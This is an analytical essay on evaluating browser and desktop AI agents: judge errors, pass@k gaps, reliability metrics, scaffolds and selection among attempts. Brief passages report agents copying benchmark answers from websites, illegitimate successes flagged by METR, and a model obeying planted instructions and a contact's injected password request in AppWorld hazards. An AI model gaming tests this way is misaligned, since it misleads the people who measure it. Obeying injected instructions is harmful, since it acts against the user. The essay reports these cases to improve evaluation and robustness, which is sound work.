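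These examples assume that the software can distinguish a technical fault from an agent's mistake. If it treated half of the agent's failures as technical faults and retried them, a task with a true success rate of 20% would have a measured rate of about 33%. Publishing the reason for each retry would let others check for this.

The opposite problem arises when testers count blocked attempts as failures. *OpenWebRL* examines 100 failed Online-Mind2Web attempts made without a service that helps browsers avoid bot checks. The largest group failed because of loading errors, access restrictions or CAPTCHAs, often after the agent followed a reasonable plan. A small number were successes that the judge had marked as failures.

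Rosset and colleagues judge each attempt by two standards, whether the user got the result and how well the agent acted given the obstacles. Scored with the Universal Verifier, a GPT-5 agent succeeded on 48.6% of Online-Mind2Web tasks by the first standard and 64.9% by the second. A report that doesn't say which standard it used leaves this 16-point difference unexplained.

### How to check a measured gap

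Tasks with only one pass are the best place to start checking for judging errors, because if that pass is false, the task no longer counts toward pass@5. The beta distribution fitted earlier to MolmoWeb-8B's results implies that about 53 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks had exactly one pass in five attempts. Reviewing those passes would cost about $530 at Careerflow's price for additional attempts. If all of them were false, pass@1 would fall by 3.5 points and pass@5 by almost 18, roughly halving the gap.

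If testers review only passes, their corrections can only lower the scores, so they should also review failures on tasks the agent usually passes. Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the judge's, as the Browserbase annotators did in their first round. They can then read the judge's reasons and record any changed verdict separately.

The second check is to measure the false-pass rate directly, on attempts that people have labelled as failures. Overall agreement between the judge and people is not enough to determine this rate. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and the judge agrees with people on 85% of attempts, the false-pass rate could be anywhere from zero to 21%. The sample also has to be fairly large, because five false passes among 100 failures are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. If errors are independent, a judge with a rate in that range would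 pass at least one of four attempts at an impossible task between 8% and 37% of the time.

Testers can use the two error rates, f and g, to correct pass@1 to (measured score − f) / (1 − f − g). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both the error rates and the score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's, and that corrections become unstable when f and g are large.

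Correcting for judging errors can produce an impossible success rate, as Rosset and colleagues' figures show. On the full Online-Mind2Web benchmark, WebJudge marked Fara-7B as successful on 32.2% of tasks. Correcting this with WebJudge's error rates on the 106 labelled attempts gives a success rate of −16%. The agent and benchmark are the same, so the labelled attempts must have differed from the full set in some way that affected the judge.

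Correcting pass@any also requires knowing whether the judge's mistakes recur on the same tasks. Testers can find out by having people label several failed attempts at each task in a sample. The correction to the gap will be large if false passes are spread thinly over many tasks, and small if the judge passes nearly every failure on a few tasks.

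## Does one success show that the agent has the capability?

Suppose an agent attempts the KBB car search five times with the same model and scaffold. It passes once, and human reviewers confirm the pass. This may not be enough to show that the agent is able to do the task but inconsistent at it.

### The argument for unreliability

An agent that has completed a task once has completed every step the task requires, so each step must be within its abilities. Its failures on other attempts must then have another cause, such as an unlucky draw of tokens or a pop-up.

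Lee argues that any model should always fail at a task it can't solve and always succeed at one it can, so mixed results point to a cause other than capability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues start from a similar premise when they ask what prevents an agent that has succeeded once from doing so reliably. In Lee's view, a lack of capability calls for a better model, whereas unreliability calls for tighter control of the agent while it works.

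The weak point in Lee's argument is the claim that a model that can solve a task should always solve it. Lee's two categories leave no room for partial ability. A darts player who hits the bull's-eye with one throw in five clearly has some skill, but few people would blame the other four throws on bad luck.

The number of attempts also affects which category a combination of model and task falls into. Lee treats a combination as a capability gap if all three attempts failed, but an agent with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row 51% of the time. With more attempts, some of these combinations would move into the mixed group, and the agent would count as unreliable on those tasks instead of incapable.

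### Could the success be luck?

When a task has few possible answers, an agent can succeed by guessing. Five random guesses at a yes-or-no question will include at least one right answer 97% of the time. With four options, the figure is 76%.

An agent is much less likely to complete the car search by luck. If KBB offered 40 makes, 30 years for each end of the range and five sort orders, an agent that guessed blindly would have one chance in 180,000. A success is therefore strong evidence that the agent understood most of the request, but much weaker evidence about any single step. An agent that handled everything else correctly but picked the sort order at random would succeed once in five attempts on average, like the agent in the example.

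An agent can also reach the right result without using the skill that the task is meant to test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports many such cases on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants that often requires web browsing. Agents went straight to websites that hosted GAIA's answers and copied them from there. Similarly, on KBB, a filter saved from an earlier session could give the agent the right list without the agent setting the years.

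Testers can catch shortcuts like these by reading the successful attempts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents mainly on software tasks, uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate on tasks that take a person more than eight hours. Testers therefore need to examine a success before using it to argue that the agent has the capability.

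### Would enough attempts complete any task?

Ordinary sampling gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a model has some chance of producing any sequence of actions that fits within the step limit, including the right one. An agent with a 0.1% chance of completing a task on each attempt has a 63% chance of completing it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If one success in any number of attempts proved capability, almost every agent would count as capable of almost any task.

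Some samplers rule out unlikely tokens. When Gupta and colleagues let MolmoWeb choose only among the 20 most likely tokens, any action that required a less likely token had zero probability. But it would be odd to say that an agent gains or loses a capability when a tester changes this setting.

A success within five attempts is stronger evidence of capability than a success within a thousand. An agent with a 1% success rate would succeed at least once in five attempts only 4.9% of the time, so one success in five suggests that the true rate is higher than 1%. This reasoning works for a task that the tester picked in advance, but it is less convincing for a task picked because the agent completed it. If an agent had a 1% success rate on each of 100 tasks and tried each one five times, it would complete about five of them at least once, and a tester who looked only at completed tasks would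 see only those.

One success shows that an agent has a capability only if there is also a minimum success rate or a limit on the number of attempts. Setting either threshold means choosing how often an agent must succeed before people say that it "can" do something.

### A weak skill can look like inconsistency

An agent that misreads one filter in three will complete a one-filter search 67% of the time, a two-filter search 44% of the time, and a four-filter search 20% of the time. Given five attempts at the four-filter search, it still has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Its scores would look the same as an agent's that makes occasional mistakes of every kind, but most people would say that it is bad at reading filters.

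The agent reads two filters out of three correctly, which could mean that it knows how to read filters but does so unreliably. Whether this is convincing depends on what the misread filters have in common. Suppose KBB shows the years as a drop-down list on one visit in five and as a slider on the other four. An agent that always handles lists and never manages sliders would complete the search once in five attempts on average. Its behaviour would be consistent, but it would lack a skill that most of its attempts required.

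In that case, the successful attempt did not include every step that the failed ones needed. The original argument depends on the agent facing the same problem in all five attempts, which is more likely on a private copy of a website than on a live one.

### Is reliability part of capability?

Some of the disagreement is about words. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate reliability from accuracy, which is the average success rate. They divide reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

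- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows when it does.

Their measure of outcome consistency is the average across tasks of (2c/n − 1)², where c/n is the observed success rate on each task. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The car search in the example scores 0.36.

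An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so a consistent agent isn't necessarily useful. On the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which Rabanser and colleagues maintain, the least accurate of 15 agents has an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another agent, with an accuracy of 50.3%, has an outcome consistency of only 0.55.

With five attempts per task, the measure equals 1 − 3.2 × (pass@2 − pass@1). MolmoWeb-8B's published results therefore give it a score of 0.58 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.65 on WebVoyager. Because the score can be calculated from the gap between pass@1 and pass@2, it can't explain that gap. An agent that struggles with sliders and one that makes scattered mistakes could both score 0.58.

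Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and τ-bench. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They used all 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, but only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. GAIA mixes browsing with running code and handling files, and τ-bench covers customer service, so neither benchmark measures browser agents specifically.

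Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Simulated technical faults had little effect on most models, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The models' confidence came to match their average success more closely, but on GAIA it distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly better than before.

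Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring capability alone would be enough for an agent that never failed, but point out that current agents are far from that. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, for example, Claude Opus 5 beat the open-weight model Kimi-K3 by 9 points on a single attempt (66.5% to 57.4%), but by 30 points on the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts (47.5% to 17.6%). In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

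METR instead makes dependable success part of its measure of capability. It records how long a human expert takes on each task, runs an agent on the task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, according to METR data that Metavert compiled. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but how long a task the model "can do" clearly depends on how often it has to succeed.

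METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even the 50% horizon combines consistent and inconsistent results. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had always succeeded on those with mixed results, it would still have failed about a third of the tasks.

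Whether the agent can do the car search depends on which of these definitions is used. If one genuine success is enough, it can. If it has to succeed at least 80% of the time, it almost certainly can't, because an agent that good would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding no more than once in five attempts. If the standard is 50%, the question remains open, since one success in five is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 66%. Rabanser and colleagues would report an accuracy of 20% and a consistency of 0.36, without deciding whether the agent "can" do the search. No definition explains why the other four attempts failed.

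### Measuring a floor and a ceiling

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, use repeated attempts to distinguish lost capability from lost reliability when conditions change. Their 618 tasks come from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps (including email, shopping and payments) that agents operate through code. Each task has a clean version and a version with up to four hazards, both with the same instruction and correct result.

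One hazard is a message from someone the user knows, asking the agent to change the task. For example, the user asks the agent to set a particular new password on a payment app, and a contact called Michael emails to suggest a different one. The other hazards are planted instructions to do something unrelated, a request that involves an app the task doesn't need, and an error message that leaves it unclear whether an action went through.

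Thirteen models made four attempts at each version. Lia and Dipta call the share of tasks completed on every attempt (pass^4) the floor, and the share completed at least once (pass@4) the ceiling. This ceiling covers only four attempts, so it isn't a limit on what the model could ever do. They count a loss of capability if a model no longer completes a task on any attempt, and a loss of reliability if it completes the task on only some attempts.

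They illustrate the method with ten imaginary tasks. A model completes nine of them on every attempt and never completes the tenth, so its floor, pass rate and ceiling are all 90%. Its pass rate then falls to 60%. If it now completes six tasks on every attempt and never completes the other four, its floor and ceiling also fall to 60%, and it has lost only capability. If it still completes each of the nine tasks on some attempts but not all, its ceiling stays at 90% while its floor drops to zero, and it has lost only reliability.

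| Model and version of the tasks | Floor | Pass rate | Ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | about 87% | 92.5% | 96.1% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with hazards | about 17% | 29.5% | 44.0% | 27 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, clean | about 8% | 33.1% | 64.9% | 57 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, with hazards | about 2% | 14.2% | 32.5% | 31 |

Each floor in this table is the ceiling minus the gap. The hazards lowered the floor for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70 points. A lower ceiling accounts for 52 of those points, and a wider gap accounts for the other 18. Lia and Dipta conclude that Sol lost some reliability but more capability. They found the same imbalance in all 13 models.

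The width of the gap can be misleading on its own. Qwen3.5 122B's gap narrowed from 57 points to 31, but the model didn't become more dependable. The share of tasks it completed at least once fell, while the share it completed on every attempt was close to zero in both versions.

As with Lee's three attempts, four failures don't prove that a model has lost a capability. A model whose success rate on a task fell from 95% to 20% would still fail all four attempts 41% of the time.

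"Capability" may also be the wrong word for some of these losses. In the version with all the hazards, GPT-5.6 Sol followed a message from someone like Michael in 57% of the runs in which it read one. An agent that sets Michael's password has shown that it can change a password, but it lacked the judgement to ignore him. Its failure counts as a missing capability only if dealing with such messages is part of the task.

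### Testing an agent that succeeds once in five attempts

Two hypothetical agents show how a tester could tell the readings apart for the car search. The search has five steps: reaching the listings, choosing the make, setting the first year, setting the last year, and sorting by price. Agent X always gets everything right except the year range, which it sets correctly 20% of the time. Agent Y gets each of the five steps right about 72% of the time. Both complete the whole search 20% of the time, and both have a pass@5 of 67%.

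| Test | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| The original search | 20% | 20% |
| The same search in different words | 20% | 20% |
| The search without a year range | 100% | 38% |
| Setting the year range only | 20% | 53% |
| Sorting by price, with everything else done | 100% | 72% |

The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that neither agent recovers from mistakes, and that wording makes no difference to either.

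Repeating the car search would give a better estimate of the 20% success rate, but it wouldn't distinguish X from Y. The tester should base that estimate on the new attempts alone, since they may have chosen this task because of the first success.

More attempts are also useful on tasks that an agent has never completed, because several genuine successes would show that it can do the task. Continued failure is harder to interpret. MolmoWeb-8B probably has about 108 Online-Mind2Web tasks with no success in five attempts. With 20 more attempts at each, it would succeed for the first time on about 56 of them under the beta distribution fitted earlier to its results, or about 48 if 10% of the benchmark is impossible for it. Chance could easily produce a difference of eight tasks, and judging the 2,160 attempts would cost about $21,600 at Careerflow's prices.

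Testers can check whether a success carries over to reworded or slightly changed tasks. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each instruction five ways. A tester could reword a request as a search for pre-owned Mercedes-Benz cars built from 2004 through 2012, most expensive first, or change it to ask for BMWs from 2006 to 2014. If the agent succeeded about as often on all of these, it would have a general method, even if the method often failed. If it succeeded only on the original request, its success probably depended on something specific to that request.

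Small samples can mislead here too. A tester would need about 80 attempts at each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40%. Even with that many attempts, X and Y would look alike, because each new version requires the same five steps.

The tester may learn more from the four failures already recorded than from many new attempts. Agent X always goes wrong at the year range. Agent Y first goes wrong there in about 31% of its failures, so four out of four would start there only about 1% of the time. If all four recorded failures started at the year range, the tester would have good reason to suspect one weak skill. If they started at four different steps, the tester could rule out an agent like X.

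The first mistake matters most, because later ones may follow from it. Failure categories also have to be narrow. Li and colleagues labelled each failed attempt with its main visible problem, and 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failures fell under "tool usage". That label covers failed lookups, unmet conditions and any other tool error the agent didn't recover from, so several different weaknesses could have caused these failures.

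Lee found that an agent's choice of tools varied slightly less between attempts when all three failed than when the results were mixed. Lee takes this as a sign that the model kept following the same wrong path.

The tester can then test the suspected weak skill by itself. On a copy of the website, software can start the agent on a page where everything except the sort order is already set. Agent X would succeed every time, while Agent Y would have only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20 attempts. As a second check, the tester can leave only the year range to set. X would then succeed 20% of the time and Y 53%.

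If the agent proves weak at setting year ranges, the same test on other websites would show how widespread the weakness is. The agent may just have trouble with KBB's slider if it sets year ranges correctly elsewhere, but if it fails on every site, it lacks a dependable skill that many web tasks require, even though it has completed this search once.

Agent Y is better described as unreliable than as missing a capability, since it usually gets every step right and its mistakes have no common source. Agent X is harder to classify. Its occasional successes show that it has some ability to set a year range, but saying that it "can do the task inconsistently" would hide the one thing it needs to improve. Real agents probably combine both patterns, so the answer may differ between tasks for the same agent.

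Even if we know which pattern an agent follows, we still don't know how much it could improve. Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds performance after training. X and Y have the same pass@5, but practice with year ranges might bring X close to 100% and help Y much less. An agent that has never completed the search might learn to do so, and training on other tasks could make X or Y worse at it.

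## Can scaffolding or selection among attempts close the gap?

A developer can change how well a browser agent performs without changing the model's weights. Each such change can help test whether the gap between single-attempt and any-attempt success comes from unreliability or missing capability. If an agent completes a task on two attempts out of five under one scaffold and on all five under another, the model could do the task and something in the first scaffold hindered it.

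### The same model under SeeAct and Browser-Use

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project ran ten model configurations on Online-Mind2Web under both SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser-Use, a browser automation framework. All the models date from 2025, and each score comes from a single run.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% | −10.3 |
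| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% | −10.0 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 32.0% | 20.0% | −12.0 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 31.7% | 18.3% | −13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | +6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high reasoning | 36.7% | 39.3% | +2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | +10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 30.3% | 39.3% | +9.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | +2.3 |

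The two scaffolds have almost the same average, 33.4% for SeeAct and 32.2% for Browser-Use, but six of the ten models score at least 9 points higher with one scaffold than with the other. Chance is unlikely to explain differences that large. If these agents vary between attempts as much as MolmoWeb-8B does, two runs of the same agent on 300 tasks would differ by less than 6 points about 95% of the time. The smaller differences for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be noise.

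A better scaffold doesn't have to cost more. GPT-5's run cost $171 under SeeAct and $736 under Browser-Use. Even if $736 is among the figures that the *Online-Mind2Web* page lists as doubled, Browser-Use cost at least twice as much for this model.

These results show that GPT-5's score under Browser-Use understates what the model can do, but not whether SeeAct makes it more consistent. The 10-point difference amounts to 31 tasks. GPT-5 might complete those 31 every time under SeeAct and never under Browser-Use, in which case the gap between its single-attempt and any-attempt success would be the same under both. Or it might be slightly less dependable on a hundred tasks under Browser-Use. Distinguishing the two would take several runs of each scaffold. In nekuda's WindTunnel test, which did use repeated runs, the screenshot agents always failed two questions that an accessibility-tree agent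 always got right, which is a clear case of the first kind.

### Scaffold comparisons from 2026

Newer browser comparisons tend to change several things at once. Gupta and colleagues report that GPT-5 completed 41.9% of Online-Mind2Web tasks when it read the accessibility tree and had 30 steps, and 57.7% when it used screenshots with a numbered label on each element and had 100 steps. The extra steps may account for much of that difference, since they alone raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 10 points. On WebVoyager, they divided the work among a planner that set the next subgoal, an operator that took each action, and a verifier that checked the latest screenshots. Success rose from 74.4% to 78.5%, but the planner and verifier were also different models from the original agent.

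The most thorough recent comparison uses terminal tasks instead of browsing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models under four general-purpose scaffolds. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 57.1% under a scaffold called OpenHands but only 30.2% under a simpler one called PI. GPT-6 Astra did better under PI, completing 60.3% compared with 49.2% under OpenHands. Which of these two models scored higher therefore depended on the scaffold.

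Li and colleagues also examined why the same model did better under one scaffold than another. Models usually tried to fix their own errors, and usually succeeded, if the scaffold reported that something had gone wrong. The PI scaffold sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on a final command that never returned. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failing actions, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of those, the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi K3 had finished its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped the run. The same design passed under two other scaffolds.

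A time limit or a clearer error message might prevent failures like these, although in a score table they look like missing capability. A browser scaffold can cause similar failures, for example by not reporting to the model that a click had no effect.

The effect of scaffolds varies a lot between benchmarks. On *GAIA*, the same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds, according to results by Starace cited in *Mingbird* (2026). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from software repair in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when a general-purpose scaffold replaced a specialised one. But in *BankerToolBench* (2026), the choice among three scaffolds affected the quality of investment-banking work only modestly, although it had a large effect on running time.

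Stronger models may depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But Li and colleagues tested even newer models, and scores still differed by up to 27 points between scaffolds, which counts against a general rule. Perhaps the scaffold matters more when a benchmark is harder for the model.

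### More steps or more attempts?

A developer limited to about 100 steps per task can use them for one long attempt or several short ones. On WebVoyager, MolmoWeb-8B completed 78.2% of tasks when it had one attempt of up to 100 steps. When it had three attempts of up to 30 steps each, it completed 86.2% of tasks at least once.

A restart helps most when an agent gets stuck. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, but half of all attempts enter a loop. A single 100-step attempt succeeds 50% of the time, because the extra steps only prolong the loop. With three 30-step attempts, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. But if the task takes 40 steps, every 30-step attempt fails.

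However, the comparison overstates how useful the short attempts are. Unless something identifies the successful attempt, the user gets the single-attempt score at 30 steps, which Gupta and colleagues found to be well below the score at 100 steps.

Allowing more steps per attempt also helps some agents much more than others. Kar and colleagues found that raising the limit from 15 to 30 steps increased Weblica-8B's single-attempt success on Online-Mind2Web from 32.6% to 39.2%. The Qwen model it came from gained almost nothing, so running out of steps can explain few of that model's failures. Kar and colleagues attribute Weblica-8B's ability to use the extra steps to its training.

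For desktop agents, whether one long attempt or several shorter ones work better depends on the total number of steps available. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu et al., 2025) tested GPT-5 on OSWorld, dividing the same total among different numbers of attempts. A single attempt did best when steps were scarce, because splitting them left each attempt too short to finish. With 200 steps in total, four attempts with a model choosing among them beat a single attempt by about 4 points, and with 1,000 steps, ten attempts beat it by about 6.

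### Voting on each action

A scaffold can ask the model for several candidate actions at each step and carry out the most common one, rather than repeating whole attempts. This should work well if failures come from occasional slips. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time would complete a 17-step task without a mistake 17% of the time. With five independent votes per step, a majority would be right 99% of the time, and the agent would complete the task 86% of the time.

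Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested selecting among candidates with the open model gpt-oss-120b. On Online-Mind2Web, where attempts averaged about 17 steps, the success rate fell as the number of candidates rose.

| Candidates per step | Online-Mind2Web | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 42.4% |
| 10 | 17.9% | 43.2% |
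| 20 | 15.1% | 43.0% |

Each Online-Mind2Web figure comes from one run, but the decline is steady, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Lee and colleagues suggest that votes for the right action may have split between slightly different versions of it. Another possibility is that the most popular action was often wrong. If a model picks the right menu 40% of the time and the same wrong menu 60% of the time, a majority of five votes will be right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the agent more consistent but also more often wrong.

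Lee and colleagues got better results with an arbiter, giving the same model the page and the list of candidate actions and asking it to choose. One arbiter call per step raised success on Online-Mind2Web to 27.4%, and a vote among ten arbiters raised it to 30.7%. The model could therefore often pick a better action than the one it would have produced most often, which suggests that some of its failures were not due to a missing skill. However, ten arbiters used about 12 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

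Arbiters sometimes overruled a correct choice that nearly all the candidates agreed on. Calling an arbiter only when the candidates disagreed avoided some of these errors and used fewer tokens. Disagreement was also a warning sign, since it was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, especially at later steps.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained a second model to check each action an agent proposes. If it classifies an action as unhelpful, it rewrites the action and the reasoning behind it before the agent acts. On six benchmarks, including the web-search test BrowseComp, a single attempt corrected this way outperformed choosing the best of three attempts. The average lead over the strongest alternative was 6.7 points for the smallest agent and 3.2 for the largest. The agent's weights stayed the same, but the second model was trained on 120,000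 curated examples, so part of the improvement came from knowledge the agent may not have had.

### How selection among attempts works

The software runs the agent k times from the same starting point and saves the screenshots and actions. A selector, usually another language model, then examines these records without being told which attempts succeeded. It picks one attempt, and the user receives its result.

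*TRACE* (2026) writes the success rate after selection as a product:

success after selection = pass@k × probability of picking a success when there is one.

The second factor can't exceed 100%, so pass@k is the upper limit for selection from a fixed set of attempts. If all four attempts at the KBB search used the wrong years, no selector could deliver the right list. Picking at random would give pass@1 on average. A system that learned from the four failures and tried again could exceed the pass@k limit.

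Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues built Behavior Judge, originally called Behavior Best-of-N, to select among attempts by agents that operate a desktop computer. For each action, a model compares the screenshots before and after, with a marker where the agent clicked and a close-up of the result, and writes down what changed. These notes form a short account of the attempt. A second model reads the accounts of all the attempts together, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and picks one attempt.

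| Agent on OSWorld | Attempts | Single attempt | After selection | At least one success | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 4 | 49.8% | 57.0% | 68.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 62.6% | 66.5% | 74.7% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 62.6% | 69.9% | about 79% | about 43% |

The last column is the improvement from selection divided by the full gap. The 79% follows from other figures in the study. GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures on 159 of the 361 tasks, and the selector picked a success on 78.4% of those, compared with about 62% for a random pick.

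Selection therefore recovered less than half of the gap, as scored by the benchmark's scripts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the selector's 35 apparent mistakes by hand and judged most of them to be acceptable solutions that the scripts had rejected, which raised its accuracy on the mixed tasks to 92.8%. But they didn't describe a similar review of its apparent successes, and reviewing the mistakes alone can raise the figure but not lower it.

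Comparing the attempts with each other seems important. Choosing the attempt with the highest score from an adapted WebJudge, which rated each one separately from 1 to 5, gave GPT-5 Mini a 50.4% success rate with ten attempts, barely above its single-attempt 49.8%. Behavior Judge, which compares attempts, reached 60.2% on the same ten. The written accounts helped too, since success fell to 56.0% when the selector saw only screenshots.

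Combining attempts from different models raises the share of tasks with at least one success, but it can make a successful attempt harder to pick out. When GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made one attempt, at least one succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, a higher share than with four attempts by any single model. The selector picked a successful attempt on only 68.4% of tasks, compared with 69.9% when it chose among four attempts by Claude alone.

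A later system, *Agent Alpha* (2026), replaces separate attempts with a tree search, which tries several branches and uses what it learns on one to decide what to try next. This addresses two weaknesses of Behavior Judge, its high cost and its inability to use what it learns in one attempt to improve another. But a tree search generally has to return to earlier states, which is much easier on a virtual machine than on a live website.

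### When more attempts stop helping

Extra attempts can fail to help if the selector accepts failed ones. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on stored attempts at 14 tasks in areas such as office work, finance and software. Each judge marked the attempts as passes or failures, and the software picked one of the marked passes at random. A single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time.

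| Judge | Success with ten attempts | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.3% | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.6% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.5% | 9 |
| Majority of those three | 31.3% | 5 |
| Claude that could inspect files | 33.9% | 5 |
| The same, with refined instructions | 45.5% | 10 |

Selecting attempts with the best judge gained 22.6 points. It was instructed to plan what to check, inspect the evidence and record its findings before deciding. Han and colleagues had refined these instructions using the judge's mistakes on other tasks, which cut the number of failed attempts it accepted from 105 to 71. Selecting with GPT-5.2 gained nothing because the attempts it accepted were no more likely to have succeeded than the rest.

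Han and colleagues kept only tasks with both successful and failed attempts, so a perfect judge with access to every stored attempt would have picked a success each time. Even the best result was far below that limit. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 14 tasks, and none of them was ordinary web browsing.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* explains why additional attempts eventually stop helping. If the software picks among the attempts a judge accepts, the chance of delivering a success is the chance that the judge accepts at least one attempt, multiplied by the share of accepted attempts that are real successes. More attempts raise only the first factor. For example, if an agent completes a task 5% of the time, and the judge accepts every success along with 5% of failures, about 51% of accepted attempts are real successes, so more attempts cannot raise the chance of delivering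 a success above about 51%.

| Attempts | At least one success | Success after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 17% |
| 20 | 64% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% |

With four attempts, the imperfect judge is almost as good as a perfect one. With 100 attempts, at least one nearly always succeeds, but the user receives a successful one only about half the time.

Better selectors can close a useful part of the gap on tasks with clear evidence. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score attempts at terminal and software tasks. When this model chose the attempt, the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. The difference was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, at 78.0% to 75.8%. Most of the model's training examples were terminal tasks, so its advantage may not carry over to web pages.

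### What would a MolmoWeb user receive?

MolmoWeb-8B's reported pass@4 of 60.5% on Online-Mind2Web uses the same automatic judge to choose among the four attempts and to score the chosen one. If the judge wrongly passed an attempt that returned, for example, the wrong list of cars, the software could select that attempt and the benchmark would count it as a success.

The published curve is enough to estimate the effect. Let F₀ to F₄ be the shares of tasks with no pass after zero to four attempts, which are 100%, 64.7%, 51.5%, 44.2% and 39.5%. If the judge accepts every real success and independently passes each failure with probability f, the share of tasks on which the user receives a real success is

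(F₀ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃) − (F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄) / (1 − f).

With no false passes, this gives the reported 60.5%. With a false-pass rate of 5%, it gives 50%, and with 10%, 38%. Both still exceed the corresponding single-attempt rates of about 32% and 28%. These estimates may be too optimistic, because a real judge also rejects some successes, and the adapted WebJudge added almost nothing when it chose among desktop attempts. A fair test would use one judge to select attempts, then have people or a separate, more accurate judge score them.

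### What stops retries on live websites?

Selection assumes that every attempt can start from the same state and that unwanted attempts can be discarded without lasting effects. That is reasonable for the KBB search, which changes nothing except perhaps a saved filter, but not for an order or an email. If an agent buys the right blazer 60% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, four attempts will include a correct purchase 97% of the time, but the agent will also buy, on average, 1.6 wrong blazers and 1.4 extra copies of the right one.

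Benchmarks don't capture this harm because they score every failure as zero. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper describes agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. An agent that gives up also scores zero, but the user is free to try again.

Running each attempt in its own virtual machine protects the user's files, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that it doesn't separate anything stored online. Two attempts can still share an inbox, a cloud folder or a shopping basket, and one might delete an email that the other needs.

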